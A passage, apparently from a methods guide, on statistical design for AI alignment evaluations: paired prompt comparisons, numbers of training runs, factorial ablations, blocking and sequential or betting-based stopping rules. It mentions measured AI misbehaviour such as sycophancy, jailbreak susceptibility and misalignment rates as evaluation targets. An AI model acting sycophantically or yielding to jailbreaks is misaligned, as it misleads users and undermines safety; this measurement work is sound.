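where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two checkpoints' rates on a prompt, σ_A² and σ_B² are their response variances, and K is the number of responses per prompt. In Miller's example with 198 prompts, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The example repeats the slip in the paired variance mentioned earlier. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

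With one response per prompt, the paired variance is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)], where ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this formula to 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15 in the median comparison.

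Kotawala warns against a common mistake: taking a sample size from a calculator that assumes one arm's rate is known exactly, then multiplying it by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. This gives about half the correct number. Telling 65% from 60% with a correlation ρ of 0.3 takes 1,028 questions, but this shortcut gives 515.

Pairing has a limited benefit when the behaviour is rare. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, it helps most if the treated checkpoint misbehaves only on prompts where the control also does. The comparison then needs about 1,560 prompts instead of 4,670. The reduction will usually be smaller with one response per prompt, because chance affects which responses show the behaviour.

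Many published differences are too small for their benchmarks to detect reliably. Kotawala calls a difference unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power. By this standard, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. No comparison with a gap above 5 points was unresolved. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro were also unresolved, even though that benchmark has 12,032 questions.

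That count rose from four to six after allowing for the grouping of MMLU-Pro questions by subject. One pair differed by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But much of the gap came from a few subjects, so accounting for clustering raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. An alignment intervention that works in only some scenario families would cause the same problem.

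A difference can be statistically significant but still unresolved by Kotawala's standard, which requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a single pair, the standard provides no information beyond the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. Calculating power from the observed difference therefore cannot strengthen or weaken the finding of a completed study. The effect size used to plan a study should be based on the decision the study will inform.

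### Adding training runs

For a claim about recipes, the number of runs has to be large enough too. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment instead of individuals. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for such trials. With runs in place of clinics, N responses per run and a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, it becomes

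runs per arm = 7.85 × [2σ² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/N] / Δ²

The table uses a σ of 4 points and rates averaging 16%.

| True difference | Runs per arm, 300 responses each | Runs per arm, unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 points | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 points | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| 3 points | 35.7 | 27.9 |

These figures use the normal distribution, which underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. Some of the formulas in Rutterford and colleagues correct for this by adding one cluster per arm, which here is one training run. With that correction, detecting an 8-point difference takes about six runs per arm. A t-test would have about 79% power with six runs per arm and 69% with five. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 36 runs per arm, where one more makes little difference.

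The last column is a lower limit. Copas and Hooper (2021) note in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* that below a certain number of clusters, no number of individuals gives the desired power. With 20 runs per arm in this example, even a million responses per run would not reliably detect a 3-point effect.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how unequal a speech recognition model's error rates were across accents, using the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. Enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the sampling interval nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation across training seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio would take 94 runs per configuration, which they call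 "more than anyone will train".

A few runs are enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two methods of training a small code model, using three seeds for each. The methods differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points in the share of programs solved, while the first seed's score was within 0.15 points of the average of the other two.

Comparing recipes on rare behaviour also takes repeated runs, although σ is probably smaller at low rates. If σ stays at a quarter of the rate, as in the example above, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 4,670 prompts per run would take about five runs per arm. The single run per arm in the earlier calculation is enough only to compare two checkpoints.

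### Dividing the budget between runs and responses

More responses per run make each run more informative but leave less money for further runs. Let a run cost C_run and a response C_resp, including the cost of judging it. If v is the response variance p(1 − p), an arm with R runs has a variance of (σ² + v/N)/R and costs R(C_run + N × C_resp). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to the product

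(σ² + v/N) × (C_run + N × C_resp)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on N. One, σ² × C_resp × N, grows with N, and the other, v × C_run/N, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

N = √[(C_run / C_resp) × (v / σ²)]

Suppose a run costs $500 and a response costs $0.05, so the cost ratio is 10,000. With a rate of 16% and a σ of 4 points, the variance ratio is 0.1344/0.0016 = 84. The best number of responses per run is then √840,000, or about 915. The budget and the size of the effect determine how many runs to train, but don't change the number of responses per run.

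The table shows what it costs to detect a 3-point difference.

| Responses per run | Runs per arm | Cost per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | $26,260 |
| 300 | 36 | $18,540 |
| 915 | 31 | $16,918 |
| 2,000 | 30 | $18,000 |
| 10,000 | 29 | $29,000 |

Using anywhere from 300 to 2,000 responses keeps the cost within about 10% of the minimum, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough. If a run cost $500,000 instead, the best number of responses would rise to about 29,000. The formula assumes that each response answers a separate prompt. Where prompts are scarce or come from a few templates, extra responses add less information than the formula implies.

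Copas and Hooper show that it is best to divide runs between the arms in proportion to their run-to-run standard deviations. If the new recipe's standard deviation is twice the control's, the new recipe should get two thirds of the runs.

### How much can a pilot tell you?

The variances in these formulas usually come from a pilot. To estimate σ², the experimenter trains a few runs of one recipe, calculates the variance of their scores and subtracts the response variance v/N. If three runs with 300 responses each have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the estimate of σ² is negative, because response noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Three runs are too few to separate σ from the response noise, so the negative estimate does not show that σ is zero.

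The number of runs needed depends on σ², so errors in σ change it substantially. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of σ implies that they needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect with 90% power, and about 40 for an effect half as large. The interval around that estimate is so wide that the number needed for the largest effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) bases its minimum detectable effect of about 0.03 on the variance between two control seeds. With two runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

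Enlarging the pilot only slowly reduces uncertainty about the required number of runs. Even with five runs in each of two arms, the 95% interval for that number extends from about half to nearly four times the estimate. Pooling repeated runs from several recipes, as described earlier, narrows the interval more efficiently. Using an estimate from a different training setup is riskier because the required number can change with the setup. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled their training data, the number of runs needed for one fairness measure fell from five to one.

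Copas and Hooper recommend planning over a range of plausible variances and choosing a design with adequate power across that range. In the example with six runs per arm, the power to detect 8 points is 79% if σ is 4 points but about 50% if σ is 6. A laboratory limited to six runs per arm should know before it starts that its power could be that low.

Prompt and response variances take much less compute to estimate because they need no extra training. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions to plan the rest of a 200-question evaluation. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add the remaining 170 questions first and then rewordings of the prompt. Adding only questions gave no further improvement once all 200 were in use.

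A pilot should not supply the effect size used to plan a comparison. An effect that looks large in two runs may be mostly luck, and a study designed to detect an effect that large will then be too small to reliably detect the true one.

### Why weak experiments exaggerate

In a weak design, only a large observed difference can reach significance. Suppose an intervention lowers misbehaviour by 3 points and the laboratory trains one run per arm, with 300 responses each. The standard error is 6.4 points, so even an analyst who knows σ needs an observed difference of at least 12.5 points for significance. Every significant result therefore exaggerates the size of the effect at least fourfold. Some also have the wrong sign, because noise can produce a difference that large in either direction.

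The table shows what happens when the true effect is 3 points and σ is known to be 4.

| Runs per arm | Power | Average size of a significant difference | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15 points | 10% |
| 6 | 21% | 6.6 points | 0.5% |
| 36 | 80% | 3.4 points | almost none |

If many laboratories ran the experiment with one run per arm and published only significant results, the published effects would average about 12 points, four times the true effect, and one paper in ten would report that the intervention does harm. Each test would still have a false positive rate of 5% when there is no effect. Publishing every estimate with its interval removes this bias, since the estimates are right on average before anyone filters them. (Picking the best of several variants causes a similar bias, which a later section covers.)

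Underpowered comparisons are a well-known problem in language research. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) for evidence of underpowered comparisons and exaggerated effects on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

Successful alignment training pushes misbehaviour towards zero, where further improvement is hard to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from 1%, the two lowest figures Kutasov and colleagues reported, takes about 770 responses per arm, even for two fixed checkpoints. If both checkpoints score 0%, the evaluation cannot rank them.

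Scores at the limit of a scale also look deceptively stable. The share of reasoning in Greek was 1.00 in all three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs, and they note that variance at a ceiling is low partly by definition. A σ estimated from such scores is weak evidence of how much the runs would differ on a harder test.

Writing scenarios that provoke the behaviour more often can reduce the number of prompts needed. If an intervention halves the rate in every scenario, detecting the change takes 197 prompts per arm at a starting rate of 20%, compared with 4,670 at 1%. But the effect may vary between scenarios. An intervention could make a model resist mild temptation and have no effect under strong pressure, or the reverse. Including several levels of pressure would show whether the effect changes, and would avoid scenarios so extreme that every checkpoint misbehaves.

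Kaur makes a related argument for skilled red teaming, in which a tester adapts each attack to the model's earlier answers. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also broke 85% of safe models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign of a hundred adaptive probes counts as one trial, because each probe depends on the last.

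Comparing average graded scores instead of rates can also reduce the number of responses needed. Converting a score from 0 to 100 into "misaligned" or "acceptable" discards the difference between an answer that was almost misaligned and a harmless one. If scores were normally distributed and the intervention shifted them all by the same small amount, comparing rates would take 2.3 times as many responses as comparing average scores when 16% of responses are misaligned, and 14 times as many when 1% are. Real scores often pile up at zero, which reduces the advantage of using averages.

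An average can also improve because mildly rude answers become polite, even if the rare dangerous ones remain. It makes sense to use the average to detect small shifts and to report the rate of serious misconduct beside it. That rate depends on the cut-off used. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cut-off from 50 to 90 and found that misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks.

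An evaluator who keeps the binary verdict can at least sample more responses to the prompts where they are most informative. Response variance is largest for prompts with a failure rate near 50% and close to zero for prompts that a model almost always or almost never fails. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) estimates these variances as results arrive and gives the noisier tasks more attempts. With budgets of 8 to 64 attempts per task, this reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 13% to 34% compared with giving every task the same number of attempts.

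## How can several changes be tested in one set of runs?

An alignment recipe usually combines several changes, and testing each in a separate experiment would multiply the number of training runs. Researchers often use an *ablation* instead, in which they remove one component, train again, and attribute the change in the score to the missing component.

### The pipeline behind a 19-fold claim

Kutasov and colleagues ran an ablation on a dataset in which users describe ethical dilemmas and the assistant advises them. They divided Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) into sections and generated scenarios from them. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario, then reviewed and rewrote it. It then answered the prompt under an extra instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it compared the whole transcript with the relevant section and rewrote the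 response.

Training on the full dataset brought Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate to about 1%. The rate was 2% without the prompt-rewriting step, which is within the error bars discussed earlier. It was 19% without the response-rewriting step, which Kutasov and colleagues credit with a 19-fold reduction.

The ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If each rate came from 400 responses, 1% would mean four misaligned ones. Two fewer would double the ratio to 38, and two more would cut it to 13, while the difference of 18 points would change by only half a point. The 95% interval would run from about 7 to 51 for the ratio and from 14 to 22 points for the difference. Chance variation between training runs would widen both. The step clearly matters, but the difference in points describes its effect more reliably than "19-fold" does.

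The result for prompt rewriting is harder to interpret because, once Claude had rewritten the responses, so little misbehaviour remained that better prompts could hardly reduce it further. Prompt rewriting might matter much more in a pipeline without response rewriting, but Kutasov and colleagues report no run that omits both steps.

### Removing, adding or combining

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, distinguishes two kinds of ablation. One removes components one at a time from the full system, and the other adds them one at a time to the baseline. A *factorial design* includes a training run for every combination of components, so three components require 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. The table gives invented, noise-free misalignment rates for such a design.

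| | Neither rewritten | Prompts rewritten | Responses rewritten | Both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added stories | 24% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Stories about well-behaved AIs added | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

Removing prompt rewriting from the full recipe raises the rate by 2 points, from 4% to 6%. Adding it to the bare recipe lowers the rate by 8 points, from 24% to 16%. If components are added cumulatively, adding prompt rewriting lowers the rate by 8 points when it comes first and by 2 when it follows response rewriting. The effects of removing each of the three components separately add up to 14 points, and the effects of adding each separately add up to 26, but the full recipe's rate is 20 points lower than the bare recipe's.

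In a factorial design, the *main effect* of a component is the average of the four runs with it minus the average of the four without it. For prompt rewriting this is

(16 + 14 + 6 + 4)/4 − (24 + 22 + 8 + 6)/4 = 10 − 15 = −5 points

The same eight runs give −13 points for response rewriting and −2 for the stories.

Suppose the scores from repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points, while the difference between the averages of two groups of four runs has a standard error of 4 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 2.8 points. To match that second figure, testing one change at a time would need four runs of the full recipe and four of each of the three reduced recipes, or 16 in total.

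### Estimating an interaction

Two components *interact* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Here prompt rewriting lowers the rate by 8 points without response rewriting and by 2 points with it, so the interaction is 6 points, though many authors report half this difference. The calculation uses four averages of two runs each, so its standard error is 4 × √(4/2) = 5.7 points, twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

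When components interact strongly, a component's main effect may not match its effect in any recipe the laboratory would use. If the laboratory has already decided to rewrite the responses, rewriting the prompts as well adds 2 points, not the average of 5.

Whether components interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Prompt rewriting loses most of its effect in points once the responses are rewritten, but it still removes between a quarter and just over a third of the misbehaviour in every row and column. Interactions in points are almost inevitable when rates are near zero, because a component cannot remove misbehaviour that another has already removed. The experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results, taking into account that ratios are unstable when rates are low.

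Running each of the eight combinations once provides no estimate of noise, because an average, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction fit the eight scores exactly. Experimenters have to repeat some combinations, use a variance estimate from earlier work, or assume that some interactions are zero.

### Training only some of the combinations

Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so five components need 32 runs. A *fractional factorial design* uses only a balanced selection of these combinations, but it confounds some effects, which means it measures only their sum.

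In the example, a half-sized design could train each component alone and all three together. The rates would be 16% and 8% for the two kinds of rewriting, 22% for the stories, and 4% for all three. The estimated effect of the stories is (22 + 4)/2 − (16 + 8)/2 = +1 point, so they appear slightly harmful. Their real main effect is −2 points, but this design adds half the interaction between the two kinds of rewriting, and that half is +3 points.

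Larger designs can confine this problem to interactions among three or more components, which are often small. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used such a design to test five changes to a language model with about 51 million active parameters. The study trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds each, and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

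| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | −0.098 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | −0.051 |
| Hybrid attention | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.019 |
| Attention gate | +0.002 |

Each effect has a standard error of about 0.0013. Assuming three-way interactions are negligible, the gains were mostly additive, but Muon lowered the loss by 0.063 without hybrid attention and by only 0.038 with it.

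Testing one change at a time would have given a different answer about the gate. Adding the gate alone to the plain model, with one seed, lowered the loss by 0.019, but the gate brought no benefit on average over the 16 combinations. Pairwise interactions do not explain the difference, because together with the main effect they predict a change of about +0.001 for the gate alone, which is about four standard errors from the observed −0.019. Some higher-order interaction is therefore probably not negligible, although the design assumes that all of them are.

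The second seed also let Sengupta measure the noise directly. With only the first seed, Sengupta had to estimate it from the spread of the effects, assuming that most were zero. That estimate was about six times too large, so the benefit of extra normalisation looked like chance.

Behavioural scores are much noisier relative to the effects of interest. If runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same 32 runs give each main effect a standard error of 1.4 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points. Most interactions would be too small to detect.

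Fractional designs also work for components outside training. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four additions to an AI agent that writes input files for simulators. They ran eight of the 16 possible combinations three times each. Semantic search lowered the quality score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other additions changed it by at most 0.011. The spread between repeats implies a standard error of about 0.009, so only the effect of search is clearly larger than the noise.

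Ho and colleagues chose this design partly because testing one addition at a time would miss a benefit that appears only when search is combined with a final validity check. However, the combinations they selected confound that interaction with the one between the other two additions. If the results suggested an interaction, the researchers would need to run some of the omitted combinations to find out which pair was responsible.

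### Blocking

*Blocking* means grouping runs that share a source of variation, such as the base checkpoint, the data order or the hardware, and comparing the arms within each group. Anything that shifts both arms equally then cancels out. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, for example, each arm had one run on four GPUs and two runs on two GPUs, so a hardware effect common to both arms could not have caused the difference between them. If one arm had used only the four-GPU machines, no analysis could have separated the effect of the hardware from that of the training method. Krishnamachari also recommends randomising the order of runs within each block, so that gradual changes in the equipment do not coincide with one arm.

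As with pairing by prompt, blocking removes a share ρ of the variance if runs in the same block have correlation ρ and the arms have similar spreads. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses this as an effective sample size, with r paired runs worth r/(1 − ρ) independent ones. In a simulated economy with 22 shared seeds, the correlations between two policies' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Pairing does not reduce the variance if the correlation is zero, and increases the variance if the correlation is negative.

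The base checkpoint can be a particularly useful block. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 base models, with two seeds each. The base models came from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe. Differences between base models from the same recipe accounted for 32% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the safety-training seed for 19%. (The data recipe accounted for the rest.)

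These shares suggest a correlation of 32/(32 + 19) = 0.63 between two safety-training arms that start from the same base model, if the base model shifts both arms equally. Each run would then be as informative as about 2.7 independent runs, though the shares have wide intervals. Using one base checkpoint for every run removes the variance from the base model but limits the conclusion to that checkpoint. Training both arms from each of several checkpoints supports a broader conclusion.

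### When sharing a seed does not help

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models two more times from its original seed, on different hardware and software. The jailbreaks that worked on the new models matched those that worked on the original only slightly better than they would have with a different seed. A laboratory therefore has to reuse the checkpoint itself to get the benefit of a shared base model.

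Even a tiny difference between recipes can undo the effect of a shared seed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) changed a single weight early in the training of a small image classifier, and otherwise identical runs ended at different solutions. Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning, which suggests that shared seeds are more useful there. But stability varied between tasks, and longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues compared weights, losses and internal representations, so the correlation between the behavioural scores of runs that share a seed still needs measuring.

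Sharing only part of the randomness between arms may do little to reduce noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, and 0.0076 when only the starting weights did. By these figures, from five runs each, giving two arms the same data order would remove about 14% of the variance.

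Adding a dataset to one arm changes the order of all its training data. To keep the shared examples in the same order across arms, a laboratory can adapt Krishnamachari's advice for simulations by fixing that order once and using a separate random stream for whatever differs between the arms.

### Four single runs of an automated laboratory

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents search for training methods that reduce alignment failures. To find out which parts of the system mattered, they varied the agents' resources in a search for methods against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They scored each setup by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the best of its first 150 methods closed.

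| Shared forum | Literature review | Internet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes, prepared beforehand | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

The main text reports a drop of about six points from removing the forum (23.3% to 17.1%) and nearly nine from removing the literature review (29.4% to 20.7%). According to the appendix, the 29.4% comes from agents without internet access, not from the full system. The second comparison therefore measures how much a review helps agents that cannot search the web. A review might help less when agents can search, but there was no run with internet access and no review to test this.

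Removing the internet raised the score by 6.1 points, almost exactly as much as removing the forum lowered it. If one run per condition were enough to show that the forum helps, it would also be enough to show that the internet hurts. Chen and colleagues call the results suggestive and note that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than these amounts.

In a second ablation, Chen and colleagues restricted the training methods the agents could propose. Plain supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap with data of the agents' choice and 6.0% with public data only. With data of the agents' choice, allowing an additional objective that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself raised the figure to 18.7%. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, even with single runs. They also suggest that self-generated data helps only with the richer objective. This is a claim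 about an interaction, but no run combined that objective with public data only.

The unrestricted system scored 23.3% after 150 methods in both ablations, so the two ablations apparently share one reference run. If that run scored high by chance, every component in both ablations looks more useful than it is.

A factorial design would need half as many searches as testing each change separately. Suppose repeated searches have a standard deviation of 6 points, so that detecting a 6-point effect takes about 16 searches in each group. Testing the forum, the review and the internet one at a time would require 64 searches, 16 for the full system and 16 for each reduced one. Running each of the eight combinations four times would give the same precision for the main effects with 32 searches. This is still a lot of computing, since each search can last 48 hours, but Chen and colleagues ran 21 searches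 for another question, testing each of three ways of seeding a team with human ideas seven times.

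## When can an experiment be stopped early?

A single search can last 48 hours, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. They can do so safely only with a test designed for repeated looks at the data, because an ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst fixed the sample size beforehand and tests once.

### Why repeated looks cause false positives

Each look at the data during an experiment is another chance to get a false positive. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a lecture on clinical trials, gives the false positive rates for a nominal 5% test with equally spaced looks. The rate rises to 8.3% with two looks, 14.2% with five and 24.8% with twenty. Five independent tests would have a higher rate, 22.6%, because each look reuses the earlier data and independent tests do not. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports false positives in 37.6% of simulated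 studies with 100 looks. The rate approaches 100% as the number of looks increases without limit.

A laboratory may test repeatedly without noticing. For example, it might score 100 prompts, get p = 0.08 and add another 100, or train three runs per arm, find nothing significant and train two more. This counts as repeated testing if the laboratory would have stopped after a significant first result, even if it reports only the last test.

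Checking a training curve until a difference appears has a similar effect. A researcher who compares the arms at every saved checkpoint has run as many tests as there are checkpoints. The corrections below do not fit this case, because a later checkpoint is a different model, not a larger sample from the same one. The gap can also be real but temporary, like the advantage that Khursheed and colleagues saw almost vanish between steps 60 and 120. The simplest remedy is to decide before training at which step to compare the arms. Another is to average over checkpoints before comparing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* does this within each phase of pre-training, separately for each seed, and then compares the seeds.

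### Planning a few looks

A *group-sequential design* fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a higher threshold at each look than a single-look test would, so that the false positive rate over all looks is 5%. The Pocock design uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts with a very high threshold and divides it by the square root of the look's number, so 4.562 at the first look becomes 4.562/√2 = 3.226 at the second.

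The table applies SISCER's thresholds for five looks to a comparison of two checkpoints with rates of about 22% and 15%. Thresholds are in standard errors, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Responses per arm | Pocock threshold | Gap needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.413 | 13.2 | 4.562 | 24.9 |
| 200 | 2.413 | 9.3 | 3.226 | 12.5 |
| 300 | 2.413 | 7.6 | 2.634 | 8.3 |
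| 400 | 2.413 | 6.6 | 2.281 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 2.413 | 5.9 | 2.040 | 5.0 |

Suppose the gap is 8 points after 200 responses per arm. An ordinary test gives p = 0.04, but the laboratory cannot stop under either design. It can stop under both if the gap is 8.5 points after 300 responses per arm.

At the last look, the O'Brien–Fleming design needs a gap of 5.0 points, slightly more than the 4.8 points of a single test. Pocock's design needs 5.9 points and therefore loses more power, and Pocock himself recommends against using it. In SISCER's example with four looks and 90% power, a study that would need 165 patients per arm without interim looks needs 168 with O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds and 195 with Pocock-type ones.

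The cruder Haybittle–Peto rule requires p < 0.001 for stopping at any interim look. Four interim looks use at most 0.004 of the permitted 0.05 false-positive rate, which leaves 0.046 for the final test. Because this calculation only adds error probabilities, the rule works with any valid test, including Fisher's exact test.

Laboratories can't always keep to equally spaced looks. *Alpha spending*, introduced by Lan and DeMets, replaces the fixed list of thresholds with a function that gives the total false positive probability allowed so far. As *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* explains, this permits unplanned or unequally spaced looks. For one direction of a 5% two-sided test, the function that resembles O'Brien–Fleming is

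α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

where t is the share of the planned data collected so far and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In SISCER's worked case the looks come at 29%, 55% and 100% of the data, which here would be 145, 275 and 500 responses per arm. The function allows totals of 0.00003, 0.0025 and 0.025, and software converts these into thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. The timing of the looks must not depend on the results. An analyst who looks again sooner because the last result was close loses the guarantee.

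### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% no matter how often the analyst checks the results or why they stop the experiment. One way to build such a test is to bet, for each prompt, that the treated checkpoint will do better, at odds that would be fair if the intervention had no effect.

The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and draws prompts in random order. Before each prompt, the analyst chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results. Let D be +1 if only the control checkpoint misbehaves on the prompt, −1 if only the treated one does, and 0 if they behave alike. The wealth then changes to

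new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λD)

With a stake of 0.4, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4, 0.6 or 1.

| Prompt | Control misbehaves | Treated misbehaves | D | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | +1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | no | no | 0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | yes | no | +1 | 1.96 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0 | 1.96 |
| 5 | no | yes | −1 | 1.18 |
| 6 | yes | no | +1 | 1.65 |

If the true rates are equal, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the wealth stays the same on average. *Ville's inequality* limits how often it can nevertheless grow large:

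P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The analyst can therefore declare an improvement once the wealth reaches 20, with a false positive probability of at most 5%. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) illustrates the same principle with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

The wealth at any stopping point is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A sequence with this property at every stopping point is an *e-process*. Dividing 1 by the wealth gives a p-value that stays valid however often the data are checked. E-values can also combine evidence about many hypotheses, which the next section covers. A two-sided test tracks a second wealth from bets on harm and rejects the null hypothesis when either wealth reaches 40.

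The stake affects the speed of the test but not its false positive rate. Suppose the control alone misbehaves on 12% of prompts and the treated checkpoint alone on 5%. At stake λ, log wealth then grows by an average of 0.12 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.05 × ln(1 − λ) per prompt. Growth is fastest at λ = 0.07/0.17 ≈ 0.41. At λ = 0.8 it is negative, so the wealth tends to shrink even though the intervention works. The best stake depends on the unknown rates, so *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) splits the initial wealth among five stakes from 0.03 to 0.5 and averages the results, which keeps the overall bet fair.

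Bets on prompts from the same scenario family are not fair, because earlier results in the family help to predict later ones. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles a similar problem by betting on whole blocks of related items. An evaluation with three core stories would then allow only three bets, one on the average difference in each story. Since a bet can at most double the wealth, three bets could never raise it above 8, which is too low for the test to reject.

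The same method can produce a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true difference. The analyst runs one betting test for each possible value of the difference and keeps the values not yet rejected. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that if an evaluator needs only the average over J equally weighted prompt families, combining separate intervals for each family gives a result at least √J times as wide as one interval from the pooled prompts. With four families, combining separate intervals therefore takes at least four times as many prompts for the same precision.

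### What does each approach cost?

If the laboratory knows how many prompts it can run, it doesn't need all the flexibility of an anytime-valid test. The table uses normal approximations to compare designs with 80% power to detect the difference described above, between 12% and 5%. All the tests are two-sided, the group-sequential designs have five looks, and the betting test uses a stake close to the best one.

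| Design | Maximum number of prompts | Average number if the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 265 | 265 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 270 | 215 |
| Pocock | 325 | 210 |
| Betting, a look after every prompt | 360 | 220 |

The sequential designs each save about a fifth of the prompts on average. The betting test has the highest maximum number of prompts, and its power would be about 65% if the laboratory had to end it after 265. O'Brien–Fleming is therefore a good choice for a planned evaluation with a fixed budget. Betting is better when the laboratory may extend the evaluation later or cannot say when it will check the results.

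A test that allows early stopping requires stronger evidence than one with a fixed sample size. Suppose only the control misbehaved on 24 prompts and only the treated checkpoint on 10. A stake of 0.4 gives a wealth of 1.4²⁴ × 0.6¹⁰ = 19.4, just short of the threshold of 20, whereas a one-sided test planned for exactly this sample would give p of about 0.01.

Published comparisons show the same trade-off. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models with 200 looks at the data. Ordinary tests produced a false ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, while Khosravi and Huo's betting method did so in 1.6%. With one planned look, the ordinary tests were wrong in less than 4% of runs. When Kotawala replaced the fixed-size test with an anytime-valid one, unresolved comparisons rose from 11 to 14 out of 40, and from four to five of the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro.

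### How much do evaluators save?

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) applied the Pocock design to stored results from 206 models that process images and text, comparing 1,000 pairs drawn from the best 50. When two models' scores differed by more than 2 points, the design usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the whole benchmark without finding a significant difference.

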